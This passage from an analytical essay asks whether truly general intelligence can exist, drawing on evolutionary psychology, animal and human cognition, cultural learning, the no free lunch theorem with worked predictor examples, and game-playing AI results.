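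Experiments on reasoning provide some support for specialised mechanisms. In one task, people decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule of the form "if P, then Q". Most people do badly when the rule concerns letters and numbers. They do much better when the rule is a social contract, such as having to meet a requirement before taking a benefit, and the task is to catch cheats. Wheeler and Atkinson describe a variation that reverses the order of the rule, so that catching cheats requires turning over the logically wrong cards. People mostly choose those cards anyway, as they would if they had a mechanism for detecting cheats instead of one for logic. Wheeler and Atkinson find this compelling but point out that some unknown general rule, different from textbook logic, could also produce the result.

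### General mechanisms with something built in

The arguments about success and options work well against a completely blank mind. But a general mechanism need not be blank.

Samuels offers what he calls the library model. People might be born with specialised knowledge, for example about physical objects or numbers, and apply all of it with one general reasoning mechanism, just as one reader can use books on many subjects. This mechanism wouldn't treat every problem the same way, because it would draw on different knowledge for each. According to Samuels, the efficiency argument shows at most that different problems need different solutions. A solution can be a body of knowledge, and he knows of no argument that a separate mechanism for each problem would do better.

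Wheeler and Atkinson agree with Symons that a universal problem solver makes no sense. But they think a relatively general one, meaning a mechanism that works in many areas, does make sense. A desktop computer is more general than a pocket calculator, which is more general than an abacus. Symons's kitchen comparison is compatible with this, since a single knife can chop carrots, onions and meat even though no one device can both broil and freeze.

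The early AI robot Shakey pushed blocks around a few rooms using a general planning system and built-in knowledge of its small world. Wheeler and Atkinson take it as evidence that a general mechanism with the right knowledge isn't paralysed by its options. They are less confident that selection would favour such a mechanism, because an evolved mind has to beat rival designs as well as solve the problems of survival. They doubt that a general mechanism would have been fast enough to beat specialised rivals, although they tentatively suggest that several related selection pressures acting at once could produce something relatively general. However, the AI of that period is weak evidence about what general mechanisms can do. Cosmides and Tooby were right in 1994 that our ancestors' everyday problems would defeat any AI system of the time, but specialised systems would have failed too.

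Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, answer the argument about success more directly. They accept that a blank mind could not have evolved, but they think built-in motives are enough to solve the problem. A hungry child knows it has succeeded when the hunger goes away. It can get food by crying, copying someone who has food or working out a plan, and hunger doesn't determine which method it uses. Hunger also narrows the options, since the child can ignore anything unrelated to food.

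This seems right. The numbered argument shows that an animal needs many built-in standards of success, such as one for hunger and another for safety, but it doesn't show that the animal needs a separate problem-solving mechanism for each. A person with many goals can use the same ability to plan for all of them.

Chiappe and MacDonald also explain why selection might have favoured general mechanisms. Cosmides and Tooby hold that complex adaptations evolve only in response to problems that recur over many generations, but the climate in which humans evolved was unstable. Pollen from Europe shows repeated changes between moist forest and cold, dry steppe over the past million years, and some swings between glacial and warm conditions took only decades. A population has about 200 generations to adapt genetically to a change that takes 5,000 years, but if the change takes 20 years, the same individuals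 have to cope with both climates, and an instinct suited to the first could be harmful in the second.

If animals keep meeting new problems generation after generation, selection can favour whatever helps with them on average. A defender of modules could reply that selection can't prepare an animal for a problem that has never occurred before. That is true of any particular new problem, but it doesn't stop selection from favouring traits that help across many of them.

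Chiappe and MacDonald give examples from birds. House sparrows have opened the doors of a bus station by triggering the automatic sensor, and crows have used cars to crack nuts. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat on long strings from a perch and found that some ravens got it by pulling up the string with the beak, holding the loop with a foot and repeating. Heinrich thought they had planned this sequence in their heads. Later experiments with New Caledonian crows suggest that at least some birds need no such plan, because seeing the meat come closer encourages them to keep pulling. Even then, the bird is using a general ability, learning from results, to solve a problem its ancestors never had.

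Massive modularity is a theory about how the mind works internally, and it implies little about how many things the mind can do. A mind with a thousand modules could be very general, like a phone with a thousand apps. Cosmides and Tooby themselves attribute the great range of human abilities to people's many specialised mechanisms. Kaufman, in *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, adds that they recognise an "improvisational" intelligence, which people use when no module fits the problem. So a reader could accept most of evolutionary psychology and still think that evolution had produced a generalist.

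### Correlated abilities in people and other animals

Kaura, in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, replies to Hoel that among most people, those with good memories tend to be good at reasoning too. One might expect the opposite if minds had to trade one ability against another. More generally, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number, *g*, for general intelligence, which is a statistical factor that captures as much as possible of what the test scores have in common.

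Researchers have looked for a general factor of intelligence in other animals. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including a maze and an odour test, and found that one factor accounted for 38% of the variation in performance. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, although the tasks relied on different senses and motives.

In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (2011), Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland compared 62 primate species using published reports of five kinds of behaviour: inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving other animals. They corrected for the greater attention scientists give to some species, such as chimpanzees. Species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others, and a single factor accounted for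 about 65% of the variation between species. High scores evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes. The scores also agreed with how well species learned in laboratory tests, which don't depend on what observers happened to notice in the wild.

These results count against the idea that each ability evolved on its own to suit a species' way of life. If it had, there would be no reason for species that are good at using tools to also be good at deception. But published reports are a rough measure of ability, and observers may be more likely to report clever behaviour in a species they already consider clever. A correlation between species also doesn't establish that one mechanism in each animal produces all five behaviours, since several mechanisms could have improved together as brains grew.

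In *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence and found it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They proposed that some modules in the mind develop automatically, with fixed content, while others form when skills acquired through general learning become fast and automatic with practice, as reading does in people. If they are right, a specialised skill in an adult doesn't establish that a mechanism for it evolved.

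David Shuker, Louise Barrett and colleagues objected that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and that researchers can't infer which cognitive mechanisms exist from a pattern in test scores. Burkart and colleagues had themselves said that the general factor needed further validation, particularly in primates. The data on individual primates are also mixed. When Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees on 15 tasks, they found a separate factor for spatial abilities instead of a single general factor.

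The criticism is a strong objection to inferring one general mechanism. It matters less for the universal organism argument, which depends on whether abilities can improve together, whatever the mechanism. Across primates they apparently did. As with the yeasts, though, greater resources could be hiding a trade-off, since the highest-scoring primates tend to have large brains. A macaque that put more of its brain into tool use might still have less left for deception. The correlations therefore count against Hoel's picture of mental abilities as sliders, where raising one mostly lowers the others, but they don't rule out trade-offs within a brain of fixed size.

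### Moravec's paradox, Carlsen and blind spots

Goldfeder and colleagues argue, without relying on a theory of modules, that two reasons people give for calling humans general are circular. One reason is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that humans can specialise in any task they choose, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons define generality by what humans can do and then find that humans are general.

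Their first piece of evidence is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He observed in the 1980s that computers could play board games well but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving, even though people find chess harder than walking across a cluttered room. The usual explanation is that natural selection shaped vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while survival never depended on playing chess. Our brains are so well adapted to walking that we don't notice how difficult it is.

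The paradox is good evidence that human abilities are uneven and that how hard a task feels to us is a poor guide to how hard it is. It is weaker evidence that humans are specialised in the sense the argument depends on, because an adaptation can be excellent at old tasks and still useful for new ones. Human hands, for example, evolved long before pianos existed, yet some people play the piano very well.

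Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people adapt poorly to tasks far from those that mattered in evolution. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom computers easily beat at chess. Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any human has achieved, while the best chess programs are rated around 3600 on lists that rank programs against each other. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but if they were, the standard formula would give Carlsen between one and two points in 100 games.

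Carlsen is not a universal chess player, but the comparison assumes that a general intelligence would have to match the best specialist, which is the scope premise again. If the question is how well an evolved brain can do something it didn't evolve for, other animals are a better comparison, and none of them can follow the rules of chess. Carlsen also calculates far less than a computer does. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, while a human player considers at most a few, so Carlsen must be extremely good at choosing which positions to consider.

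The argument that people can't see their own blind spots is harder to answer. If there were a kind of problem that no human could recognise as a problem, people would leave it off every list of important tasks, and the lists would make humans look more capable than they are.

Still, people often discover blind spots that they can't perceive. Nobody normally notices the blind spot in the eye, but the French physicist Edme Mariotte found it in the 1660s by working out where it should be and testing for it. People can also be bad at a task and still learn it or find another way of doing it. Goldfeder and colleagues correctly note that many animals echolocate much better than people, but people worked out how bats do it, built sonar, and in some cases learned to echolocate themselves. Some blind people click their tongues and use the echoes to judge the position and even the shape of objects,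 though they are much worse at it than bats.

Humans may also have blind spots that nobody will ever find. No evidence could rule them out, so people should be more modest about how general human intelligence is. But this possibility doesn't help to decide whether a machine could be more general than we are, because a machine might have fewer blind spots or just different ones.

### From the Moon to the tardigrade

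Yudkowsky, in a reply to Chollet published by MIRI, offers the Moon landings as a counterexample to the claim that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human. He argues that people have walked on the Moon, which octopuses can't do, because human brains solve a much broader problem than octopus brains. Our ancestors never lived in a vacuum, but the Moon has enough in common with the Earth for human reasoning to work there. For example, an electron has the same charge on the Moon as on Earth, so what people had learned in the laboratory still applied.

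Yudkowsky concedes that this isn't absolute generality. Human intelligence would be useless in a universe where the future had nothing to do with the past. He argues that the real universe isn't like that, so the failure wouldn't matter. He responds similarly to Chollet's example of a human brain in an octopus's body. The part of the brain that controls movement might not be able to adapt to eight limbs, but a person with some simple controls could probably learn to operate an octopus-like robot, as people learn to fly planes.

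The Moon landings are a useful example because they separate fitness from intelligence. The human body is no better adapted to the Moon than a dog's. Without a suit, a person there would lose consciousness within seconds, like any other mammal, and the astronauts survived only by taking a small part of the Earth's environment with them. Yet people solved the problem of getting there, which would be surprising if intelligence depended on the problem exactly as fitness depends on the environment.

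Kaura goes further and claims that humanity as a civilisation is a reasonable approximation of Hoel's universal organism. People have settled almost every interesting place on Earth and use resources that no other animal can. Kaura admits that a tardigrade might survive a catastrophe that killed us, but argues that people can remove every tardigrade from a square kilometre if they want to, while tardigrades can't do the same to people.

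The record of where people have lived supports part of this. In *Defining the 'generalist specialist' niche for Pleistocene Homo sapiens* (2018), the archaeologists Patrick Roberts and Brian Stewart reviewed evidence from about 300,000 to 12,000 years ago and argued that our species differed from other human species by living in deserts, tropical rainforests, high mountains and the far north. They called our species a "generalist specialist" because different populations specialised in different extreme environments. Hunters in the Sri Lankan rainforest, for example, lived largely on monkeys and squirrels, while people in the Arctic hunted very different animals with different tools. Brown rats are generalists in a different way, since most rely on much the same abilities wherever they live.

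Outside these places, the human record is much thinner.

| Environment | Human presence |
|---|---|
| Deserts, rainforests, high plateaus, Arctic coasts | Populations that have supported themselves for thousands of years |
| Antarctica | At most a few thousand people at a time, living on supplies from elsewhere |
| Low Earth orbit | A few people at a time, continuously since 2000, with supplies from Earth |
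| The Moon | Twelve visitors, who stayed for about three days at most |
| Deep-sea vents | Brief visits in submersibles |

Humanity isn't a universal organism in the strict sense, since people don't reproduce at deep-sea vents. Humans make up only about 0.01% of the mass of living things, while bacteria make up more than a tenth. But by one 2018 estimate, humans weigh more than eight times as much as all wild mammals, including whales.

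Kaura's tardigrade example also changes the test from fitness in a place to control over what happens there. It is reasonable to care about control, which may be closer to what people fear from a superintelligence. But human control is more uneven than Kaura suggests. People eradicated smallpox, but malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year after more than a century of effort, and large cities still struggle to control rats.

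Intelligence does not account for all of the human geographic range, either. Many Tibetans have a version of the gene *EPAS1*, spread by natural selection, that helps them live in thin air. Humans are therefore better described as unusually broad generalists than as nearly universal organisms. Even so, people displaced large specialised predators over much of the world, which counts against Kelly's claim that a general-purpose mind can do many things only passably.

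### Individual brains or culture

Kaura's claim is about a civilisation, and Kaura calls individual humans "pretty useless" by comparison. No individual starting from scratch could have achieved any of our impressive intellectual feats. For example, around 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme to land humans on the Moon, and they relied on mathematics and metallurgy that had taken centuries to develop.

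Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich gave the best-known version of this argument in *The cultural niche* (2011). They accept that people may be cleverer than other animals but deny that anyone is clever enough to work out how to live in even one difficult habitat. To survive an Arctic winter, an Inuit family needed caribou-skin clothing, lamps that burned seal fat, and a way to find and harpoon seals at holes in the ice. People made many small improvements to each of these over generations, and those who use them often don't know why every detail matters. People copy what successful members of their group do, make occasional improvements and pass on the result.

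Explorers who lacked such knowledge often died where local people lived comfortably. Henrich gives the example of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They were presumably as intelligent as anyone else. They ate nardoo, a fern that was also eaten by the local Yandruwandha people, but didn't prepare it in the traditional way, which removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. They grew weaker although they had plenty to eat, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

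Groups can lose such knowledge too. In the 1820s an epidemic among the Inuit of north-west Greenland killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fish spears. The survivors remembered these tools and badly needed them, but couldn't make them. They recovered the skills only after Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in the 1860s. If individual ingenuity were the main reason humans succeeded in the Arctic, somebody should have reinvented the kayak within those 40 years.

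Comparisons with apes support the same conclusion. In 2007 Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social tasks, which included learning a solution by watching someone else, they succeeded about 74% of the time and the apes about half as often. Children's reasoning improves a great deal later, so the results don't show that adults reason no better than chimpanzees, only that children surpass chimpanzees at learning from others before they do at solving physical problems.

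Chollet argued against general intelligence by pointing to the importance of culture. Children who grow up without human company never develop human intelligence, he said, so intelligence can't just be a property of the brain. Yudkowsky replied that evolution would be expected to produce this result. If something is always present in a species' environment, such as light or other people, the species will evolve to rely on it. The visual cortex doesn't develop properly without light, but that doesn't mean light contains the instructions for seeing. He added that human civilisation had no outside teacher, so people must have produced its knowledge themselves.

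Yudkowsky is right that brains matter too. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son for nine months. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never to speak. A chimpanzee surrounded by human culture can absorb only a little of it. So human intelligence must depend on both a brain that is unusually good at learning from others and a large store of things to learn. That brain could be a specialised adaptation for learning from other people that happens to give access to almost everything anyone has worked out.

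The mapping premise is weaker if individual brains account for most of what humans can do. Selection for one way of life would then have produced an organ that also works on many problems that never arose in that life. There could still be a limit somewhere above human ability.

If culture deserves most of the credit, the premise is easier to defend. Each person might then be a specialist, and humanity would look a little like Darwin's tangled bank. An Inuit seal hunter who moved to the Kalahari would do badly at first, as would a Kalahari tracker in the Arctic. But this is mostly because learning takes time, and years spent learning to hunt seals can't also be spent learning to track antelope. Knowing how to hunt seals doesn't make a person worse at tracking antelope, whereas a polar bear's thick fur, which it can't take off like a parka, makes it worse at living in the desert.

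A population can avoid even this limit, because its members can learn different skills. It can add the knowledge needed for a new environment without losing what it knows about the old ones, provided enough people keep practising the old skills, whereas a species that adapts genetically to heat can lose its tolerance of cold.

Kaura thinks a machine could combine knowledge better than people do. People have to use language, which is slow and vague, and millions of them each learn the same basic things. A single system could connect its parts much more efficiently and waste less effort on repetition. This is plausible, but the success of civilisation isn't good evidence for it, because different people hold the surgeon's skills and the pilot's, so those skills can't interfere with each other as they might in a single machine.

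## The no free lunch theorem and the problems the world presents

So far the mapping premise has been an analogy between minds and species. The no free lunch theorem seems to make the analogy unnecessary, because a theorem would apply to brains, civilisations and computers alike. Chollet cited it when he denied that general intelligence exists, and Goldfeder and colleagues cite it against any definition of AGI that requires true generality.

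### What the theorem assumes

The best-known version comes from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It concerns search. Imagine looking for the deepest point of a lake by lowering a weighted line from a boat. The searcher learns the depth only at the spots they try, but can use the depths found so far to choose the next spot. In the theorem, the lake is a function $f$ that gives each of a finite number of points one of a finite number of values, and a search algorithm is a rule for choosing the next point. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

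$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Here $d_m$ is the list of values found in the first $m$ measurements, and the sum covers every possible function. So if every possible lake counts equally, both algorithms are equally likely to produce any given list of depths. A searcher who always heads for deeper water does no better on average than one who heads for the shallows or picks spots at random.

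If every function is equally likely, the depth at an untried spot is equally likely to be any possible value, whatever the searcher has found right next to it. It therefore makes no difference which untried spot the searcher measures next.

Wolpert and Macready count only measurements at new points and ignore how long an algorithm takes to choose them. They also assume finite numbers of points and values, which is true of anything a digital computer can represent. Their most important assumption here is that all possible functions are weighted equally. In almost all of these functions, the depth varies at random from one spot to the next.

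The weights don't have to be exactly equal. The algorithms also tie if one averages their results over every way of shuffling a single lake's depths among its spots. But real lakes have slopes, which shuffling destroys.

### Three points and eight labellings

Wolpert had published a similar theorem about learning in 1996, and a small case of it is easy to prove by hand. Suppose three points are each labelled 0 or 1, which gives eight possible labellings. A rule takes the labels of the first two points and predicts the label of the third.

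The eight labellings form four pairs, and the two members of a pair differ only in the third label. The rule sees the same two labels for both members, so it makes the same guess for both and is right about exactly one of them. Any rule is therefore right on exactly four labellings out of eight, however clever it is. For example, this is what happens to a rule that repeats the second label:

| Labels seen | Guess | Right on | Wrong on |
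|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 000 | 001 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 011 | 010 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 100 | 101 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 111 | 110 |

Now suppose that only the two constant labellings, 000 and 111, occur. The rule that repeats the second label is then always right, and a rule that predicts the opposite is always wrong.

Much less structure than this is enough to break the tie. If all eight labellings occur but 000 and 111 are each twice as likely as each of the others, repeating the second label succeeds 60% of the time. If 001 and 110 are the ones that are twice as likely instead, the same rule succeeds only 40% of the time.

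The theorem also has a worst-case version, which doesn't average over problems. Unless a learner has enough training examples for the number of possible inputs, it will fail on some problem. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) relates the number of examples needed to how unevenly the data are distributed. If a million inputs are possible but only a hundred ever occur, all equally often, the number of examples a learner needs is closer to a hundred than to a million.

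### Knowing which structure the world has

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that pointing out that the real world isn't random isn't enough to answer the theorem. He uses the equal weighting of problems as a tool for comparing algorithms and never meant it to describe the world. The fact that some problems are more likely than others doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use, as the 60% and 40% cases illustrate. The algorithms tie again when their performance is averaged over every possible way in which problems could be unevenly likely.

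Wolpert's best example compares two ways of choosing a learning method. One scientist tests several methods on data held back from training and keeps the one that predicts best, while another runs the same test and keeps the worst. The second scientist does as well as the first when their results are averaged over all possible problems. Nobody would want to work like the second scientist, but Wolpert says that nobody has formalised the assumption about the world that justifies this preference.

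Past success can't supply the assumption either. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove this by treating each past problem as one data point in a larger learning problem, to which the theorem applies again. They illustrate it with a toy model of evolution in which each creature is born with a fixed rule that turns any number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures whose rule returns the same number survive. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained every possible rule in equal proportions, only one in 19 survivors gets through a fourth day with a new number, the same fraction as if there had been no earlier selection.

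Wolpert's argument is the strongest version of the sceptics' mathematical case, and he is right that every learner needs some assumption that it didn't get from data. But this is the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century, and it affects specialists as much as generalists. An orca that is good at catching seals relies on tomorrow's seals behaving like today's. The observation premise also relies on induction, because it generalises from the species biologists have studied to those they haven't.

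The toy model also shows why the theorem is an odd basis for an argument from biology. If problems were as patternless as the equal weighting implies, selection for surviving one winter wouldn't help an animal survive the next, and evolution wouldn't have produced well-adapted specialists. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that problems in nature have patterns because simple rules turn up more often than complicated ones when molecules arrange themselves at random.

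*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from the theorem that no notion of "general learning" is independent of an assumed distribution of tasks. This seems right, but it rules out very little. AGI only has to perform well in one universe, as an introductory article on AISafety.info points out. Someone who says that humans are better learners than octopuses is talking about tasks in this universe.

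### Hoel's broader principle

In his essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel accepts that the theorems are true but points out that they cover every possibility without weighting each one by how likely it is. He relies instead on his broader No Free Lunch principle. This avoids the objection about random lakes, but the proof no longer supports his argument, so he needs other evidence.

Hoel's main evidence is evolution, where gains in one environment often, but not always, cause losses in others. Even if they always did, he would need a reason to think the same is true of minds. If his reason is that minds resemble species, his principle depends on the mapping premise and can't also support it.

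Hoel also has some evidence from AI. He mentions how hard it was to get a neural network trained on one task to perform well on another, and describes a talk by Julian Togelius, who designs programs that play computer games. Togelius and his colleagues had tried a number of fairly simple programs on a range of games, and none did well at every game. This is the right kind of evidence because it doesn't come from biology. But it may only reflect how limited those programs were, and it is much weaker now that, as Hoel later noted, single agents do very well across multiple tasks.

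Hoel also claims that his principle applies more strongly the more changeable the environment is, and the more evenly likelihood is spread over diverse environments. This is true at the extreme, because the theorem assumes that likelihood is spread evenly over everything. But very diverse environments can still have a lot in common. Deserts, forests and sea ice look very different, but objects fall and animals leave tracks in all of them. A learner can cope with great diversity if what it has seen is informative about what it hasn't.

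### What breadth costs a predictor

Yudkowsky made this point with coins in his MIRI reply to Chollet. Suppose a predictor has to give the probability of heads for each flip in a sequence. The narrowest predictor he considers gives heads a probability of 0.73 every time. This is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but the predictor can't adjust to any other coin.

Laplace's rule of succession can. It assumes that the coin has some fixed chance of landing heads and that all values of this chance are equally likely at the start. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the probability it gives to heads on the next flip is

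$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Before any flips, the estimated probability of heads is 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it is 5/6, which leaves 1/6 for tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it is 151/227, or about 0.67.

One can measure what this flexibility costs with a standard penalty called log loss. A predictor that gave probability $p$ to what actually happened pays $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a 50–50 guess costs one bit per flip, and being confidently wrong costs much more. These are the total penalties over 200 flips:

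| Result of 200 flips | Always 0.5 | Always 0.73 | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 heads (73%) | 200 | 168 | 172 |
| 14 heads (7%) | 200 | 358 | 78 |
| 100 heads (50%) | 200 | 234 | 204 |

Laplace's rule uses about 4 more bits than the specialist on the coin the specialist was built for, but 280 fewer on the coin that rarely lands heads. On a fair coin, where there is nothing to learn, it uses only about 4 more bits than a 50–50 guess.

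Laplace's rule can't recognise order, though, because it only counts how many heads and tails have occurred. If they alternate perfectly, it still needs 204 bits. A person who guessed 50–50 for ten flips, noticed the alternation and then gave each correct result a probability of 0.99 would need about 13. Yudkowsky therefore ranks humans as more general than Laplace's rule, and Laplace's rule as more general than the fixed guess.

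Yudkowsky puts Solomonoff induction at the top, an idealised method that considers every computer program that might be producing the sequence and gives shorter programs more weight. It can learn any pattern that a program much shorter than the available data could generate. He concludes that none of these predictors has to do much worse than a 50–50 guess on pure noise, so breadth has a downside but is "not all that expensive".

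The general reason is a short calculation, which Ebtekar and colleagues also use. Suppose a predictor combines many others by averaging the probabilities they give to the whole sequence, with starting weight $w_i$ on predictor $i$. The combined probability is then at least $w_i$ times the one that predictor $i$ gave. So the combination's total log loss is at most $\log_2(1/w_i)$ bits more than predictor $i$'s, however long the sequence is. With equal weights, a combination of 1,024 specialists loses at most 10 bits more than the best of them, and a combination of a million loses at most 20 more. If half the weight goes to the 50–50 guess, the combination loses at most one bit more than that guess on any sequence, even one chosen by an adversary.

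The mapping premise ignores an important difference between predicting and having a body. A predictor can start as a mixture of a thousand specialists and shift its weight to the right one as evidence comes in. An animal can't be born part orca and part camel and then develop into whichever suits its environment, though some animals can do a little of this. Certain water fleas, for example, grow defensive spines when they detect predators. The hypothesis that a coin alternates between heads and tails does almost no harm while it has little weight, unlike a polar bear's fur in the desert.

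Yudkowsky uses a similar idea to answer Chollet's example of the human brain in an octopus's body. The brain's built-in expectations might be a limit, like the fixed guess of 0.73, or only a starting point. A predictor that follows Laplace's rule as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails also begins at 0.73, but after a thousand flips with 70 heads it has moved to 0.13. It is an empirical question whether the part of the brain that controls movement is more like the fixed guess or the predictor that learns.

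People see patterns in random sequences and keep poor track of frequencies, so an unaided person might well do worse than Laplace's rule on an ordinary biased coin. That makes the coin ranking less firm than it looks, although a person can learn the formula too. Log loss also ignores how much computation a predictor needs. Running a thousand specialists takes roughly a thousand times as much computation as running one, and nobody can run Solomonoff induction at all, because no general method can determine which programs will ever produce more output.

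Ebtekar and colleagues add that, for any predictor a computer can run, there is another that needs about the same computing time and confidently predicts the opposite. On some sequences, the second outperforms the first by an unlimited margin. Sceptics are therefore right that no predictor anyone could build is the best everywhere, but a buildable predictor could still be far more general than Laplace's rule or a person.

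### Structure shared by real data

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used real data to test whether the problems people care about have enough in common for one learner to handle many of them. They measured structure by how much the data could be compressed. Random data can almost never be compressed much. Fewer than one in 500,000 random strings of a given length can be shortened by even 20 bits. But when they used trained neural networks to compress the labels in sets of images and tables, most of the labels took up far less space than random ones would. This all but rules out the theorem's assumption for those datasets.

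Goldblum and colleagues also deliberately trained small networks designed for photographs on the wrong kind of data. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and online clicks and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. These networks are built on the assumption that nearby pixels are related, which makes no sense for a table. The networks still predicted new rows well. The researchers attribute almost all of this success to a general preference for simple solutions.

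Language models have a similar bias towards simplicity. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) gave much higher probabilities to number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, than to more complicated ones, and the bias was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even untrained models with random parameters were biased towards simple, repetitive sequences, so training text can't be the only source of the bias.

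Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems should have no part in arguments about which assumptions to build into a learner. That goes a little too far, since, as Wolpert points out, every learner has to assume something. The datasets Goldblum and colleagues used are also a biased sample, because people mostly collect and publish data when they expect it to help them predict something. The bias matters less than it might, since people will mostly want machines to do the same kind of task. The experiment with tables showed only that a network designed for photographs can do well on tables too. Methods designed for tables may do better, as the sceptics would expect.

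Ebtekar and colleagues object that what counts as "simple" depends on the programming language, a problem that also affects Legg and Hutter's measure. They address this by giving Solomonoff induction access to everything its designers already have, such as software, stored data and the internet, and counting a program as short if it is short when it can use those resources. They then prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains extra information about the data it has to predict, such as tomorrow's football results.

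On this account, a specialist's advantage comes from knowing something the general learner doesn't, and giving the general learner the same information removes the advantage. But the result assumes unlimited computation. Ebtekar and colleagues think modern AI systems roughly approximate this ideal, though they call the evidence preliminary. With limited computation, a specialist could still do better by not wasting any on irrelevant possibilities.

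### Finite energy and hard planning problems

Goldfeder and colleagues make two other arguments in their 2026 paper, both based on limited resources. One is that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This argument is separate from the no free lunch theorem, although they present it as a restatement. It is only about the resources that computation uses, which the theorem ignores.

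The argument relies on something like an even split, and also on every task needing its own share of energy. Memorising phone numbers does work this way, because learning one doesn't help with the next. But a child who learns long multiplication can multiply any of infinitely many pairs of numbers without studying each pair. Laplace's rule similarly handles every possible bias of a coin with one short formula.

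The argument refutes one definition of generality, strong performance on anything computable, because most computable tasks have nothing in common that a learner could use. It doesn't apply to definitions that involve a limited range of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues also call a definition by researchers at Google DeepMind infeasible, but that definition requires performance at or above human level on a wide range of tasks, not an infinite one. They reject most of the other definitions they list, including Hassabis's, for misusing the word "general", but misusing a word doesn't prevent anyone from building the systems described.

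A more modest claim holds for a finite list of tasks. Given equal resources, a specialist should usually be at least as good at its own task as a system that also has to do others. The size of any advantage depends on how much the tasks help or hinder each other, which has to be measured.

Their other argument concerns planning. In a standard planning problem, a planner has a list of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions that change some of them, and a goal. With 100 facts there are about $10^{30}$ possible situations, and even the shortest plan can be very long. Moving 64 discs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, takes at least $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ moves. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every such problem quickly, and most of them believe that none exists. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that there is no reason to expect generality across arbitrary environments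 to require little computation, whereas a specialist can avoid the worst cases by restricting the problems it takes on.

This result rules out a planner that quickly solves every problem anyone could pose. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't make planning impossible in practice. A worst-case result implies that some problems are hard, but gives little indication of how common they are. For example, no known method quickly finds the shortest route through every possible set of cities, yet in 2006 researchers found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points from a chip design. People can't solve the worst cases either, so the result doesn't undermine any definition that requires only human-level planning, or planning somewhat better than ours.

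It also doesn't clearly favour specialists. A specialist avoids the worst cases by using some regularity in its problems, such as the fact that a delivery driver's stops lie on a map. A general planner could check for the same regularity and use the same shortcut, though checking would take extra work. If it found no shortcut, it could settle for a plan that was good enough or give up, as people do.

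## Whether AI systems trade one task against another

Researchers have to measure how much a machine's ability at one task reduces its ability at another. Hoel's 2017 essay in The Intrinsic Perspective includes two findings about machines, one on game-playing programs and one on networks that struggled with a second task. Both were fair descriptions of AI at the time, but AI has changed a lot since.

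### Games that no single program could win

Hoel's video game evidence probably comes from *Matching Games and Algorithms for General Video Game Playing* (2016), by Bontrager, Khalifa, Togelius and colleagues. They ran 23 programs on 49 simple arcade games, including versions of Space Invaders, Pac-Man and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Most of the programs tried out moves in a simulator of the game before making them. Each program played each game 25 times, for a total of 1,225 plays. The best program, NovTea, won 637 of them, or 52%, and there were four games that no program ever won.

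Different programs were best at different games. Bontrager and colleagues also mention that changes to a popular search method can improve its play in one game and worsen it in another, as Hoel's principle predicts. But the programs' total wins differed widely, which would not have happened if every strength came with an equal weakness. A player that chose its moves at random won 122 times, about a fifth as often as NovTea. One program can therefore be much more general than another even if none is best at every game.

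Bontrager and colleagues then combined two of the programs using a simple rule. A program called adrienctx plays the games in which the player's character has an action button and can die, and NovTea plays the rest. Adrienctx won 496 times on its own, but the combination won 695 times, more than any single program. They derived the rule from the same 49 games, so it might have worked less well on others. However, *Algorithms that select which algorithm should play which game* (Togelius, 2016) describes an earlier agent of this kind that outperformed each of its component programs on games outside its training set.

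Hoel took the uneven results as an example of a general limit, while Togelius treated them as an engineering problem. Togelius wrote that researchers want a single algorithm that can play any game well, and that one way to get closer is to combine the best programs for each type of game into one.

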